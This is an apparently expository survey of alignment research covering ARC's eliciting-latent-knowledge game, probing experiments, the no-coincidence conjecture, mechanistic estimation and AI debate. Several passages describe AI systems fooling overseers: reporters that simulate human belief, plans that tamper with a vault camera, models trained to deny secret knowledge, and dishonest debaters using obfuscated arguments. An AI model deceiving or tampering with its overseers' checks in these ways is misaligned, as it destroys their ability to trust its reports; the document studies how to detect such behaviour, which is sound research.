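At least two reporters fit such training data perfectly. The direct translator finds the relevant facts in the predictor's internal state and puts them into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the predicted video. They give the same answers whenever people can see what happened, as they can in every training example. When a picture hides the theft, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". If the people labelling the data make a mistake, the human simulator fits the data better, because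 it copies the mistake.

Christiano and colleagues make this more precise by supposing that the predictor and the humans both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which, and a reasoner can use it to infer the unknown variables from the known ones. The predictor might have a variable for what is at every point in space, while the human has a single variable for the diamond's location. The direct translator searches the points until it finds the diamond, then sets the human's variable to that location. The human simulator copies only the video and the actions, then infers the rest as a human would.

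### Rounds about the training data

In each round, a builder proposes a training strategy. A breaker then describes a possible world in which the strategy might produce a bad reporter, including how the predictor and the humans reason and what that reporter does. The builder may object that the world makes no sense or that training would find the honest reporter. If the objection fails, the builder needs a new strategy. Every strategy must use only slightly more computation than training the same system without a reporter, since developers might otherwise skip it.

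Training on easy questions can still produce a human simulator, so the builder looks for labels from someone who knows more than the observers. A trusted person operates the vault by hand, tries to fool the observers, and then labels the video with what really happened. Suppose people could think of 100 flaws in the camera's software. The operator considers flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. An observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nobody touched the camera. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the label wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

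The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter matches the direct translator on every case a human operator can stage, but it misses tampering that exploits a fact about transistors no human knows.

The builder therefore tries to extend what humans know. AI assistants run experiments and explain the results, and the operator uses this knowledge to set up harder cases. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest. The breaker responds that gradient descent may acquire some knowledge with far fewer resources than people need to reach it through explanations. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take much less compute to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. When resources are limited, the predictor may still contain information that the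 assisted humans lack, and the bad reporter would leave it out because it simulates those humans.

Next the builder gives up on explanation and searches directly for the change to the humans' model of the world that would let them predict the videos best. This proposal, known as imitative generalization, might close the gap within the budget. But the model that predicts best may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could predict the next frame but could not say whether the diamond was in the room, so they could not label the data. Christiano and colleagues call the task of matching models whose variables differ in this way ontology identification.

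### Rounds about penalties

From here on, the builder accepts that both reporters fit the data and adds a training penalty that should be larger for the human simulator.

A penalty on complexity can favor the direct translator when the predictor is small, but the breaker can defeat it by making the predictor bigger. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas the direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. Suppose that describing human reasoning takes 10 million numbers. A translator for a small predictor might take 1 million, so the penalty would select the translator. But a translator for a bigger predictor that represents the world as atoms or fields might take 100 million. The human simulator would stay the same size, so the penalty would select the simulator instead.

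The builder switches to penalising computation. The human simulator must reason through a human's model to answer even one question, while the direct translator can look up results that the predictor has already computed. A larger predictor slows the lookup but also does more of the work in advance. The breaker's counterexample needs an extra assumption, that human-style reasoning takes fairly little computation on the training questions. Extremely hard problems, such as reading an encrypted message without the key, would defeat both reporters and so favour neither. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample weaker than the earlier ones, and leave open whether a clever choice of questions could give the direct translator a lasting speed advantage.

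A more targeted penalty grows with how far the predictor's computation must run before the reporter can answer. The predicted video comes at the end of that computation. Suppose a thief hides the theft behind a fake screen, which later rips. The direct translator can report that the diamond is gone once the predictor has computed that the thief takes it, but the human simulator must wait until the predictor has computed whether the rip will show on the video.

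The breaker imagines a more careful thief, who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the predictor has computed that the camera has been tampered with, a reporter can infer that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it. A reporter that says "yes" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so finishes earlier than the direct translator, so the penalty favours it.

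The builder also tries to use the fact that a translator works with only one predictor. A translator that tests whether variables 38 and 187 are equal will produce nonsense when attached to a predictor that stores other things in those variables. The human simulator needs only the video and the actions, so it works with many predictors, and the builder penalises it for that. The breaker responds with a human simulator that first checks whether it is attached to the expected predictor and outputs nonsense if it isn't. This check is simple if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation of many atoms obeying a few laws would.

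Finally, the builder compares answers across inputs. If two situations are nearly identical and the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where people could see it, it is probably simulating people. A bad reporter would then have to keep all its answers consistent, which might take more work than telling the truth. The breaker replies that a false but consistent story probably exists and might be easy to find, since the checks depend only on what humans can notice. Christiano and colleagues admit that the breaker's argument is far from conclusive, so the builder has not clearly lost this round.

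### Comparison with a security game

| | Ballot game from section 1 | Builder–breaker game |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker knows | The whole scheme except the key | The whole training strategy |
| What the attacker chooses | Messages and requests | How the predictor and the humans reason, and which reporter training finds |
| What limits the attacker | Polynomial running time | The world must be plausible, and the bad reporter must do at least as well in training as the honest one |
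| Who decides the winner | The challenger, by comparing two bits | People, by judging whether the model "knew" better |
| What a successful design establishes | No efficient attacker wins, if an assumption holds | Nobody has thought of a counterexample yet |

The breaker wins by showing that the model gives one answer while "knowing" that another is better. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowing, but they offer criteria. The question should concern something concrete, the model should be able to predict how people use the question's words, and some feature of the model's computation should track the fact and help the model predict. They don't claim that anyone can test these criteria on an arbitrary model, and they write that "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment".

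They argue that this does little harm for now, because in every counterexample so far the failure is obvious. That is fair for a thought experiment, in which the breaker stipulates what each variable means. In a trained network nobody can look up which numbers represent the thief, so people could disagree from the start about what the network knows.

Christiano defends the approach by comparing it with early cryptography. In *My research methodology*, he describes cryptographers telling stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually arriving at definitions such as semantic security. By this comparison, work on latent knowledge is roughly where encryption was before 1982. Even if the builder succeeds, Christiano expects only convincing arguments and some years in which nobody finds a plausible failure, not a proof of safety.

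The breaker's stories can fail too. Christiano imagined an AI that predicted everything by simulating physics in full detail, then realised that no computer can do this for a scene that includes itself. He then imagined instead an AI that reasons in high-level but alien terms, and this story raised the original difficulty again.

### The prize contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the game to the public in January 2022. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy that survived every counterexample already published. It listed nine features of the world that a strategy had to handle together, such as a predictor that is much larger than the human's model but has a shorter description. This list is the closest thing the problem has to a definition, although ARC acknowledged that its rules were not fully precise.

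The list already included answers to some outside suggestions. One suggestion was to detect hidden tampering by its similarity to visible tampering, since both should begin with nearly the same steps. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes an AI that first commits to a hash, a short fingerprint, of its next 50,000 actions and installs a device that cuts the AI's power if it departs from them. Changing any one action then stops the tampering instead of making it visible.

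In the first round, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals in all and awarded $274,000, through 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize for an idea that was new to ARC and either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. Most proposals explored approaches that ARC had already considered.

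The most common kind of winning proposal rewarded the reporter for helping a second AI, for instance to guess the predictor's internal state. Honest answers should carry a lot of information in a simple form, but a reporter could also pass information through its choice of words. Proposals that addressed this by restricting the answers and checking their consistency won prizes, because the breaker could defeat them only by also assuming that some questions, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, have answers that people can't check against anything else. The reporter can then use its answers to those questions as a code.

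Sam Marks suggested requiring the reporter's answers to change smoothly. Suppose that in a series of thefts, a screen goes up in front of the camera in 1 second, then 0.5, then 0.25, until it goes up between two frames and nobody can see it happen. The human simulator reports a theft nine times and then reports none, while the direct translator's answers barely change. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its beliefs as sentences. Inserting the word "not" changes such a predictor's state only slightly but greatly changes what that state represents, so the direct translator's answers also change abruptly.

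Another group of proposals was to detect the human simulator by its resemblance to other programs that predict human behaviour. ARC countered with an obfuscated human simulator, citing indistinguishability obfuscation, which also lets the attacker beat efficient defenders in the backdoor game. An obfuscated simulator might be useless for predicting anything else about people, so a test based on resemblance would miss it.

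The contest made the test stricter, since a strategy that survives the January 2022 list can fail on the longer one, but it did not change the meaning of "knows".

### Experiments on trained networks

Researchers have also looked for latent knowledge in real language models, which requires some measurable substitute for knowing. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues used consistency. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two texts, one answering "yes" and one answering "no", and records the model's internal activations on both. It removes the average difference between "yes" texts and "no" texts, then trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations and outputs the probability that a text is true. If the probe outputs p₁ for the "yes" text and p₂ for the "no" text, training minimises

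(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second penalises uncertain outputs. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while two outputs of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25. The method uses no human labels, so it doesn't train the probes to imitate human answers. Across six models and ten datasets, the probes were on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites this work as evidence that models represent the truth internally even when their outputs are unreliable.

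But a probe can also get a perfect score of zero by tracking any other feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. It only has to output 1 and 0 for even questions and 0 and 1 for odd ones. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2023 and showed that the problem arises in practice. When they added one of two irrelevant words to each question at random, the probe often learned to detect the word. When they added a character's opinion, it often learned the opinion, which is close to what a human simulator does. This attack showed that consistency was too weak as a working definition of knowledge.

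Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose then fine-tuned "quirky" language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the text. They knew the right answers and when the models would depart from them. They trained probes on labelled examples without Bob's name and tested them on examples with it. The name made the models' outputs much worse at separating true statements from false ones. The best probe recovered 89% of this loss, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. Probes worked especially well in the middle layers, before the network had formed its output, which fits the reasoning behind the downstream penalty.

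This was roughly the builder's original strategy of training on easy questions and hoping for honest answers to hard ones, and it mostly worked. But the test was easier than the vault example, because people could check all the answers and the models didn't need concepts that humans lack.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues later trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it, as in the game Taboo (*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, 2025). The word never appeared in the training data or the prompt. They recovered it both by questioning the model and by examining its activations. One technique, the logit lens, converts activations from a middle layer into words as if they came from the last layer. Another, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations into many simpler features.

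A follow-up experiment compared the two kinds of access more thoroughly. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model, for example, gave replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. Another language model acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret. Techniques that used the activations consistently raised the auditor's success rate, but the best results in all three settings came from black-box techniques based on prefilling, in which the experimenter writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue.

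ARC, by contrast, had expected that a solution would probably have to use the model's internals. The result is compatible with that expectation because these models could already state the secret and fine-tuning had only taught them not to, so prefilling the start of their response was enough to reveal it. If a model's knowledge could not readily be expressed in human language, prefilling would probably produce whatever a person would say.

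Work in 2026 has concentrated on new training methods. *Split Personality Training* trains a second persona within the model that can use the model's internal states directly, rather than an external program that tries to decode them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* trains a model under oversight of varying quality, tells it how good the oversight is, and then asks at deployment for the judgment of an ideal evaluator.

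ARC had considered a very similar proposal in the prize contest, with each label marked by a number n for how carefully people had judged the case. A model could learn how people produce labels at each n in training without learning much about an n that nobody reached. Asked for a label at such an n, the model might treat the number as a typo. The counterexample doesn't show that language models behave this way, but it suggests testing the method on questions that even the best evaluators in training got wrong and whose answers the experimenters know some other way.

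### Is the worst case the right case?

Many people object that trained networks may never resemble the breaker's worlds. Buck Shlegeris makes this objection precise in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*. If an opponent is optimising against you, a rare failure is as bad as a common one, because the opponent will find it. But gradient descent is not an opponent, so the danger depends on how common bad models are among those that training could produce. If half are good, the chance of getting a good one is about half.

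Both situations occur in the vault example. Once the reporter is a human simulator, the search over actions will favour plans that fool people, so pessimism about those plans makes sense. But the training that selects the reporter doesn't optimise for dishonesty, and most of the counterexamples concern that training. They show that a strategy can fail, but not how often it would, and ARC itself claims only that the failures are possible.

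ARC gives several reasons for working this way regardless. Methods that rely on people being able to catch an AI's mistakes could stop working soon after AI overtakes people, with little warning from earlier experiments. Researchers can also test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. Christiano answers the objection that real networks are too messy to reason like a Bayes net by saying that he knows of no alignment method that works because a network is messy. A method that fails on simple reasoning is therefore unlikely to succeed on complicated reasoning.

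The last reply is the most persuasive, but it shows only that there is no good argument for a strategy that loses on paper. Such a strategy might still work, as the probes on quirky models mostly did. The other replies explain why a worst-case solution would be valuable, but give little reason to think that one exists. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that one exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then looked for formal statements, beginning with a paper on the presumption of independence, a problem it described as central to its approach to latent knowledge.

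## The no-coincidence conjecture and estimating behaviour without sampling

Mathematicians believe, without a proof, that every digit appears equally often in the decimal expansion of π. The mathematician Timothy Gowers explains such beliefs with a no-coincidence principle: if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, there would have to be a reason, and nobody has seen any sign of one.

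The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes the same holds for neural networks. A trained network predicts its training data far better than a network with random weights, and this would be an outrageous coincidence if nothing in the weights explained it. With an explanation, developers might be able to tell whether a model does well for the right reasons. No builder in the builder–breaker game found a reliable way to do this. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this hope into a conjecture precise enough to be true or false.

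### Heuristic arguments

The explanation need not be a proof. A heuristic argument gives a good reason to expect something without establishing it, often by presuming that two things are independent until someone points out a connection. For example, about one in 14 numbers near a million is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime for about one in 190 values of n near a million. The sum of these chances over all n is infinite, so there should be infinitely many such pairs.

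The same argument predicts infinitely many prime pairs n and n + 1, which is wrong because one of the two is always even. The estimate is easy to correct once someone points this out. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026) claims that whenever a heuristic argument fails, a more sophisticated one explains the failure.

### Two versions that failed

ARC chose Boolean circuits because they let it define a coincidence precisely. Each version of the conjecture is that an efficient verifier exists for a particular surprising property. The verifier takes a circuit and an advice string, which is meant to point out the structure responsible for the property. If a circuit has the property, the verifier must accept it with some advice string of polynomial length, but for 99% of random circuits it must reject whatever the advice.

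In the first version of the conjecture, the circuits had one output bit and the property was that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. A verifier can run the circuit on 20 random inputs and accept if every output is 1. A random function would pass this test about once in a million tries. This verifier satisfies the conjecture without using the advice or explaining the circuit's behaviour.

ARC then considered circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, and the property of never outputting all zeros. Sampling no longer helps, because if n is 100, a random function outputs all zeros on about one input in 2^100, which is too rare to find by sampling. This change improved the definition by the test in section 1, because the sampling verifier satisfies the old wording but not the new one.

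The all-zeros version failed because random circuits don't behave like random functions. Under some of the most natural ways of sampling them, most deep circuits give the same output for every input. If that output is a fixed string of n bits, it usually isn't all zeros, and this needs no special explanation. The verifier would have to accept these circuits, so it could not reject 99% of random ones. The always-1 version had the same problem.

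### The reversible version

A reversible circuit uses only gates that never send two inputs to the same output, so it can't become constant. Consider reversible circuits with 3n bits in and 3n bits out, and call one zero-avoiding if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time verifier V with two properties:

- For every zero-avoiding circuit C, there is an advice string s, of length polynomial in the size of C, such that V(C, s) = 1.
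- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such s exists.

Suppose n is 10, so the circuit works on 30 bits. Then 2^20 (1,048,576) inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should do so. The chance that none does is (1 − 1/1,024)^1,048,576, which is about e^(−1024), or 10^−445. For general n, it is about e^(−2^n).

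Some circuits are nevertheless zero-avoiding. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten ones, and the advice only has to describe the row of NOT gates.

At n = 10, luck could still produce other examples. ARC suggests drawing circuits with n² layers of n gates, where each gate is one of 40,320 possible kinds. That allows more than 10^4,600 circuits, so an enormous number of them should avoid zeros by chance, even at odds of 10^−445. At n = 20 there are fewer than 10^70,000 circuits and the chance is about 10^−455,000, so luck is no longer a plausible explanation for even one such circuit. The conjecture, like most of the theorems on backdoors, is about what happens as n grows.

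A verifier also has to accept some circuits that are not zero-avoiding. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. Only 2^n different inputs to the scrambled part end in n zeros, and each has a 2^−n chance of producing an output that does too. On average one will, and the chance that none does is about 1/e, or 37%. No visible structure separates the zero-avoiding 37% of these circuits from the rest, so the verifier should accept any circuit of this kind when given advice that identifies the unchanged bits.

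### The relation to NP = coNP

ARC thinks the conjecture would be false without its tolerance for mistakes. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check efficiently, and coNP is the class whose "no" answers have such proofs. Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ.

Deciding whether a circuit is zero-avoiding is at least as hard as any problem in coNP. To show this, ARC takes an ordinary circuit D with n input bits and one output bit, and builds a reversible circuit that acts on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. The new circuit changes nothing if D(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. When z is all zeros, the output therefore ends in n zeros exactly when D(x) = 1. So the new circuit is zero-avoiding if and only if D is unsatisfiable, meaning that it never outputs 1. (The post's footnote has "satisfiable"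 here, which is a slip.)

If the verifier never wrongly accepted a circuit, every unsatisfiable D would have a short proof of unsatisfiability, so NP would equal coNP. The conjecture requires much less, since the verifier only has to reject 99% of random circuits, and circuits built from D in this way are far from random.

Nobody seems to have published a proof or a refutation of the conjecture, and either would be hard to obtain. If NP = coNP, the conjecture is true, because zero-avoiding circuits are rare. An unconditional refutation would therefore prove NP ≠ coNP, and with it P ≠ NP, so a realistic refutation would have to rest on an unproved assumption. ARC suspects that the conjecture is true but can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out that some circuit avoids zeros by chance. It also reports that many theoretical computer scientists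 think the conjecture is false. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones.

### From circuits to wide networks

Reversible circuits are very different from neural networks. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for random neural networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, as they would be for a random function. For this to happen, the activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum, must be nonlinear and average to zero over Gaussian inputs.

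The ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has an average of about 0.4. If two inputs to a very wide ReLU network start out uncorrelated, their correlation is 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and keeps rising towards 1. A deep ReLU network therefore produces similar outputs for almost all inputs, much as deep random circuits do. If we subtract the average from ReLU, a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two, and eventually disappears.

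Dunbar and Aaronson propose a new coincidence for such networks, in which no input from a chosen set gives an output with only negative numbers. They don't test whether such coincidences have explanations. Their analysis also leaves out small effects of finite width, and for most activation functions the width must grow exponentially with the depth.

### The matching sampling principle

Later in 2025 ARC adopted a measurable goal. Developers usually estimate a network's average behaviour by running it on random inputs, which works poorly for rare events. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Finding a single case would take about 10^18 samples. If developers can tell from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, they can estimate the three probabilities separately, using about three million samples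 in total, and multiply them.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* proposes the matching sampling principle. For every network architecture, there should be an estimator that reads the weights and an explanation of about the same length. For any tolerance ε, it should meet three requirements:

1. It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² random inputs.
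2. Its mean squared error is no larger than that of averaging over those inputs.
3. It is mechanistic, which roughly means that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

As first stated, the principle allowed the explanation to contain the answer. ARC fixed this by splitting the input into a context c and a remainder x, and requiring the estimator to estimate the average over x for a randomly chosen c. If c has 100 bits, there are 2^100 possible questions, far too many for the explanation to list the answers. This change also meets the test for an improved definition, because it rules out explanations that only state one answer.

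The principle rests on the belief that structure can make up for not sampling. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might output 1 on 49% of inputs when a rough argument predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. But if only the first ten bits affect the output, and the explanation includes this fact, the estimator can get the exact answer by checking only 1,024 inputs.

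### What "mechanistic" means

ARC says it has no clear definition of "mechanistic". Its usual rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. The *Mike's-Eye View* illustrates this with the question of how many numbers up to 2^30 (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score.

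Suppose we check 1,000 random numbers and find 520 even and 480 odd, for a total score of +40. Sampling divides this by 1,000 and estimates an average of 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts from a heuristic argument that the scores are balanced and unrelated to each other. Under that argument, the 1,000 checked scores give no information about the other billion, so the estimator takes the rest to sum to zero, divides 40 by 2^30, and gets almost exactly zero. If the scores behave like coin tosses, the true average is typically about 0.00003 away from zero, so the mechanistic estimate is over 1,000 times closer to it than 0.04 is.

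This estimate could be terrible if the heuristic argument were wrong. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replies that there would then be a reason for the error, which someone could supply as advice. This reply still depends on the no-coincidence principle. A mechanistic estimate can also be useless even if its method is sound. ARC's *AlgZoo* gives the example of guessing that a model which chooses among ten numbers is right 10% of the time.

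The missing definition matters more for the general principle than for a single algorithm. People can usually agree whether a particular algorithm relies on samples, but without the third requirement, sampling itself would satisfy the principle.

### Random multilayer perceptrons

ARC's clearest success is with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and applies an activation function to each result. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output over Gaussian inputs of a particular network with random weights, without running the network.

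For a single ReLU unit with a standard Gaussian input, a formula gives the average output, 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this to within 0.001 by sampling would typically take about 340,000 samples. Wu and colleagues extend this calculation from the formula to whole networks by tracking cumulants, which are numbers that describe a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure how the distribution departs from a Gaussian. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the input and calculates approximate cumulants for each layer in turn.

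For a network of width n and fixed depth, sampling reaches a mean squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n²/ε². The new algorithm needs time proportional to n/ε², if ε is at most about 1/n. For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, that is about 10^9 operations instead of 10^12, ignoring constants. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU.

At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. The advantage was greatest for rare events. Using as much computation as about 5,700 samples would take, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. That many samples would usually include no such event.

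These measures of compute count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the unoptimised code often takes longer than sampling in practice. It also compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, with each training step as the inductive step. The Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers further problems, including random logical formulas and random matrices.

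In all these cases the weights or formulas are random, so they contain no learned structure and the estimator needs no explanation as input. The results support the matching sampling principle in the setting where it relies least on the no-coincidence principle. In a trained network, particular high-order cumulants can become important, and the estimator would need advice about which ones to track. As of June 2026, ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

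### Mechanistic anomaly detection and Matolcsi's objections

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had earlier planned to use explanations for mechanistic anomaly detection. The detector would start from an explanation of why a model usually gets good results, and flag any input where a good result came about differently. In the vault example, it should raise an alarm when the camera is showing only a picture of the diamond. Researchers have built practical detectors with this aim, such as the functional attribution test for backdoors, but ARC says nobody has turned the general idea into a well-defined conjecture. ARC has mostly set the idea aside while it works on explaining why models do well at all.

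In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, Hilton (2025) recommended three critical posts by David Matolcsi, who had left ARC that January. Matolcsi's main worry was about facts that a network learns from its data. For example, a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama", and nothing inside the model explains why, so an explanation has to include this as a brute fact. But an explanation that can also include "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact is useless for finding deception, and Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which brute facts to allow.

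ARC's 2026 answer is to accept brute facts only about the data. It now holds that everything about a pure computation has an explanation, including how much less often a chess program wins after losing its queen. For the data, ARC would look for the simplest facts that account for the model's performance. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. The *Mike's-Eye View* adds that learning about the world from samples is safe because nature, unlike the model's weights, has not been optimised to look good to us.

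Another objection was that a search for explanations might run out of compute before it reached the part of the model that plans a deception. If the model had learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but had not learned about gravity, the search might waste its compute deriving Newton's laws. ARC now wants one explanation of the whole model, about as long as the model's weights, and leaves unstructured details to the estimator's own computation. This removes the need to choose what to explain, but it requires explaining everything the model has learned.

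Matolcsi also pointed out that some explanations rely on goals. For example, we expect food in a shop because competent people have the job of stocking it. If a competent AI has the goal of making the camera show a diamond, that explains the picture equally well whether the diamond is safe or stolen. ARC agrees that this is a danger when an AI builds another AI to do its work, and says ARC's methods would not guarantee that the second AI is aligned.

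These answers make ARC's claims easier to test, but they also make more depend on explaining trained networks, which ARC can't yet do. Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 to work on this. In *Returning to ARC*, he says it is very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but gives less than even odds that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon by training. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals at about 10%, and thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

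## Debate between AI systems as an interactive proof

The previous two sections dealt with attempts to find out what a model knows by examining its internals. Debate tries to draw this knowledge out by having two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge. Its theory comes from interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a statement is true. An interactive proof must meet two conditions:

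- **Completeness:** if the statement is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier with high probability.
- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, no prover convinces the verifier with more than a small probability, whatever it says.

Suppose a friend tells a colour-blind man that his two balls have different colours. He shows her the balls, hides them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. She says whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, she is right every time. If the balls are identical, she can only guess, and the chance that she guesses right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

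In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that a polynomial-time verifier can settle any problem in PSPACE by interacting with a single prover. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. But the method needs an exact mathematical description of the problem. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that it fails if the computation consults a black box, such as human judgement, and that no method with a single prover works for all such computations. With two competing provers, the PSPACE result still holds when the computation consults a black box.

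### The debate game of 2018

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems on a game. Two systems, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which said the most true and useful things, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge didn't know about the passport problem or the express service, but can still assess Bob's last statement.

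Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play gives the right answer. They illustrate this by counting the primes below a million, of which there are 78,498. If one debater, Alice, claims 78,500, she must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and at least one of these counts must be false. Her opponent, Bob, picks a false one, Alice divides that range in two, and they repeat the process until a single number is left after about 20 rounds. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime, which is easy.

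*AI safety via debate* gives the debaters unlimited computing power, which the prime-counting example requires. For 2,048-bit numbers, the debate would take only 2,048 rounds, but Bob would have to count the primes in astronomically large ranges to know which half was false. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only". Their proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they say experiments must test in each setting. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge needs to inspect only about log n bits of a debate on an n-bit question, which reduces the judge's work but not the debaters'.

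### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported trials in which people debated physics problems before judges who knew less physics. The researchers changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a way to win, much as in the later builder–breaker game. For example, dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To counter this, the researchers added cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved at the moment of the statement. For human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate took the place of the copy.

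They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which are unrelated to program obfuscation. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that there is a flaw somewhere, but neither can find it. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for arguing for any false claim F:

1. Choose a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, as far as anyone can tell.
2. Argue that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these steps is false. If A is true, it can't imply F, and if A is false, the first step is wrong.
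3. To defend any step S, choose a new uncertain statement B. Argue that B implies S, and that if B implies S, then S is true. If S is true, both of these new steps are true. If S is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on whether B is true.
4. Defend the new steps in the same way, and so on.

After ten rounds of splitting, the argument has 1,024 steps, and exactly one is false. Each step on its own is 99.9% likely to be true. The honest debater can only pick a step at random and will almost always pick a true one.

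A judge can't just distrust long arguments, because a correct argument may also have 1,024 steps, and a dishonest opponent can insist that one of them must be wrong. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied, and that a judge could not tell these from honest ones.

They concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust two kinds of argument: those short enough for the debaters to check in full, and those that fail only if many steps are wrong. This reduces the class of problems that debate can decide from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a verifier that may use randomness.

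### Limiting the honest side's work

The 2018 theorem was still correct, but its definition left out the honest debater's computing time. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires that the honest side be able to win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited time, and that the judge consult human judgement only a few times. The prime-counting debate satisfies the old definition but not this one, so the attack led to a better definition, according to the test in section 1.

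In the simplest protocol that meets the new definition, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find any mistake by going through the steps one by one. If Alice has drafted a contract with 10,000 clauses, a human judge has to read only the disputed part.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so a second theorem treats human judgement as a probability. It requires that if each probability shifts by at most x, the probability of the final verdict shifts by at most Kx. The number of human judgements then grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. With K = 1 and the constants in the published protocol, the judge still needs about 20 million answers to the one disputed question, because it must detect an error of 1/600 in Alice's stated probability.

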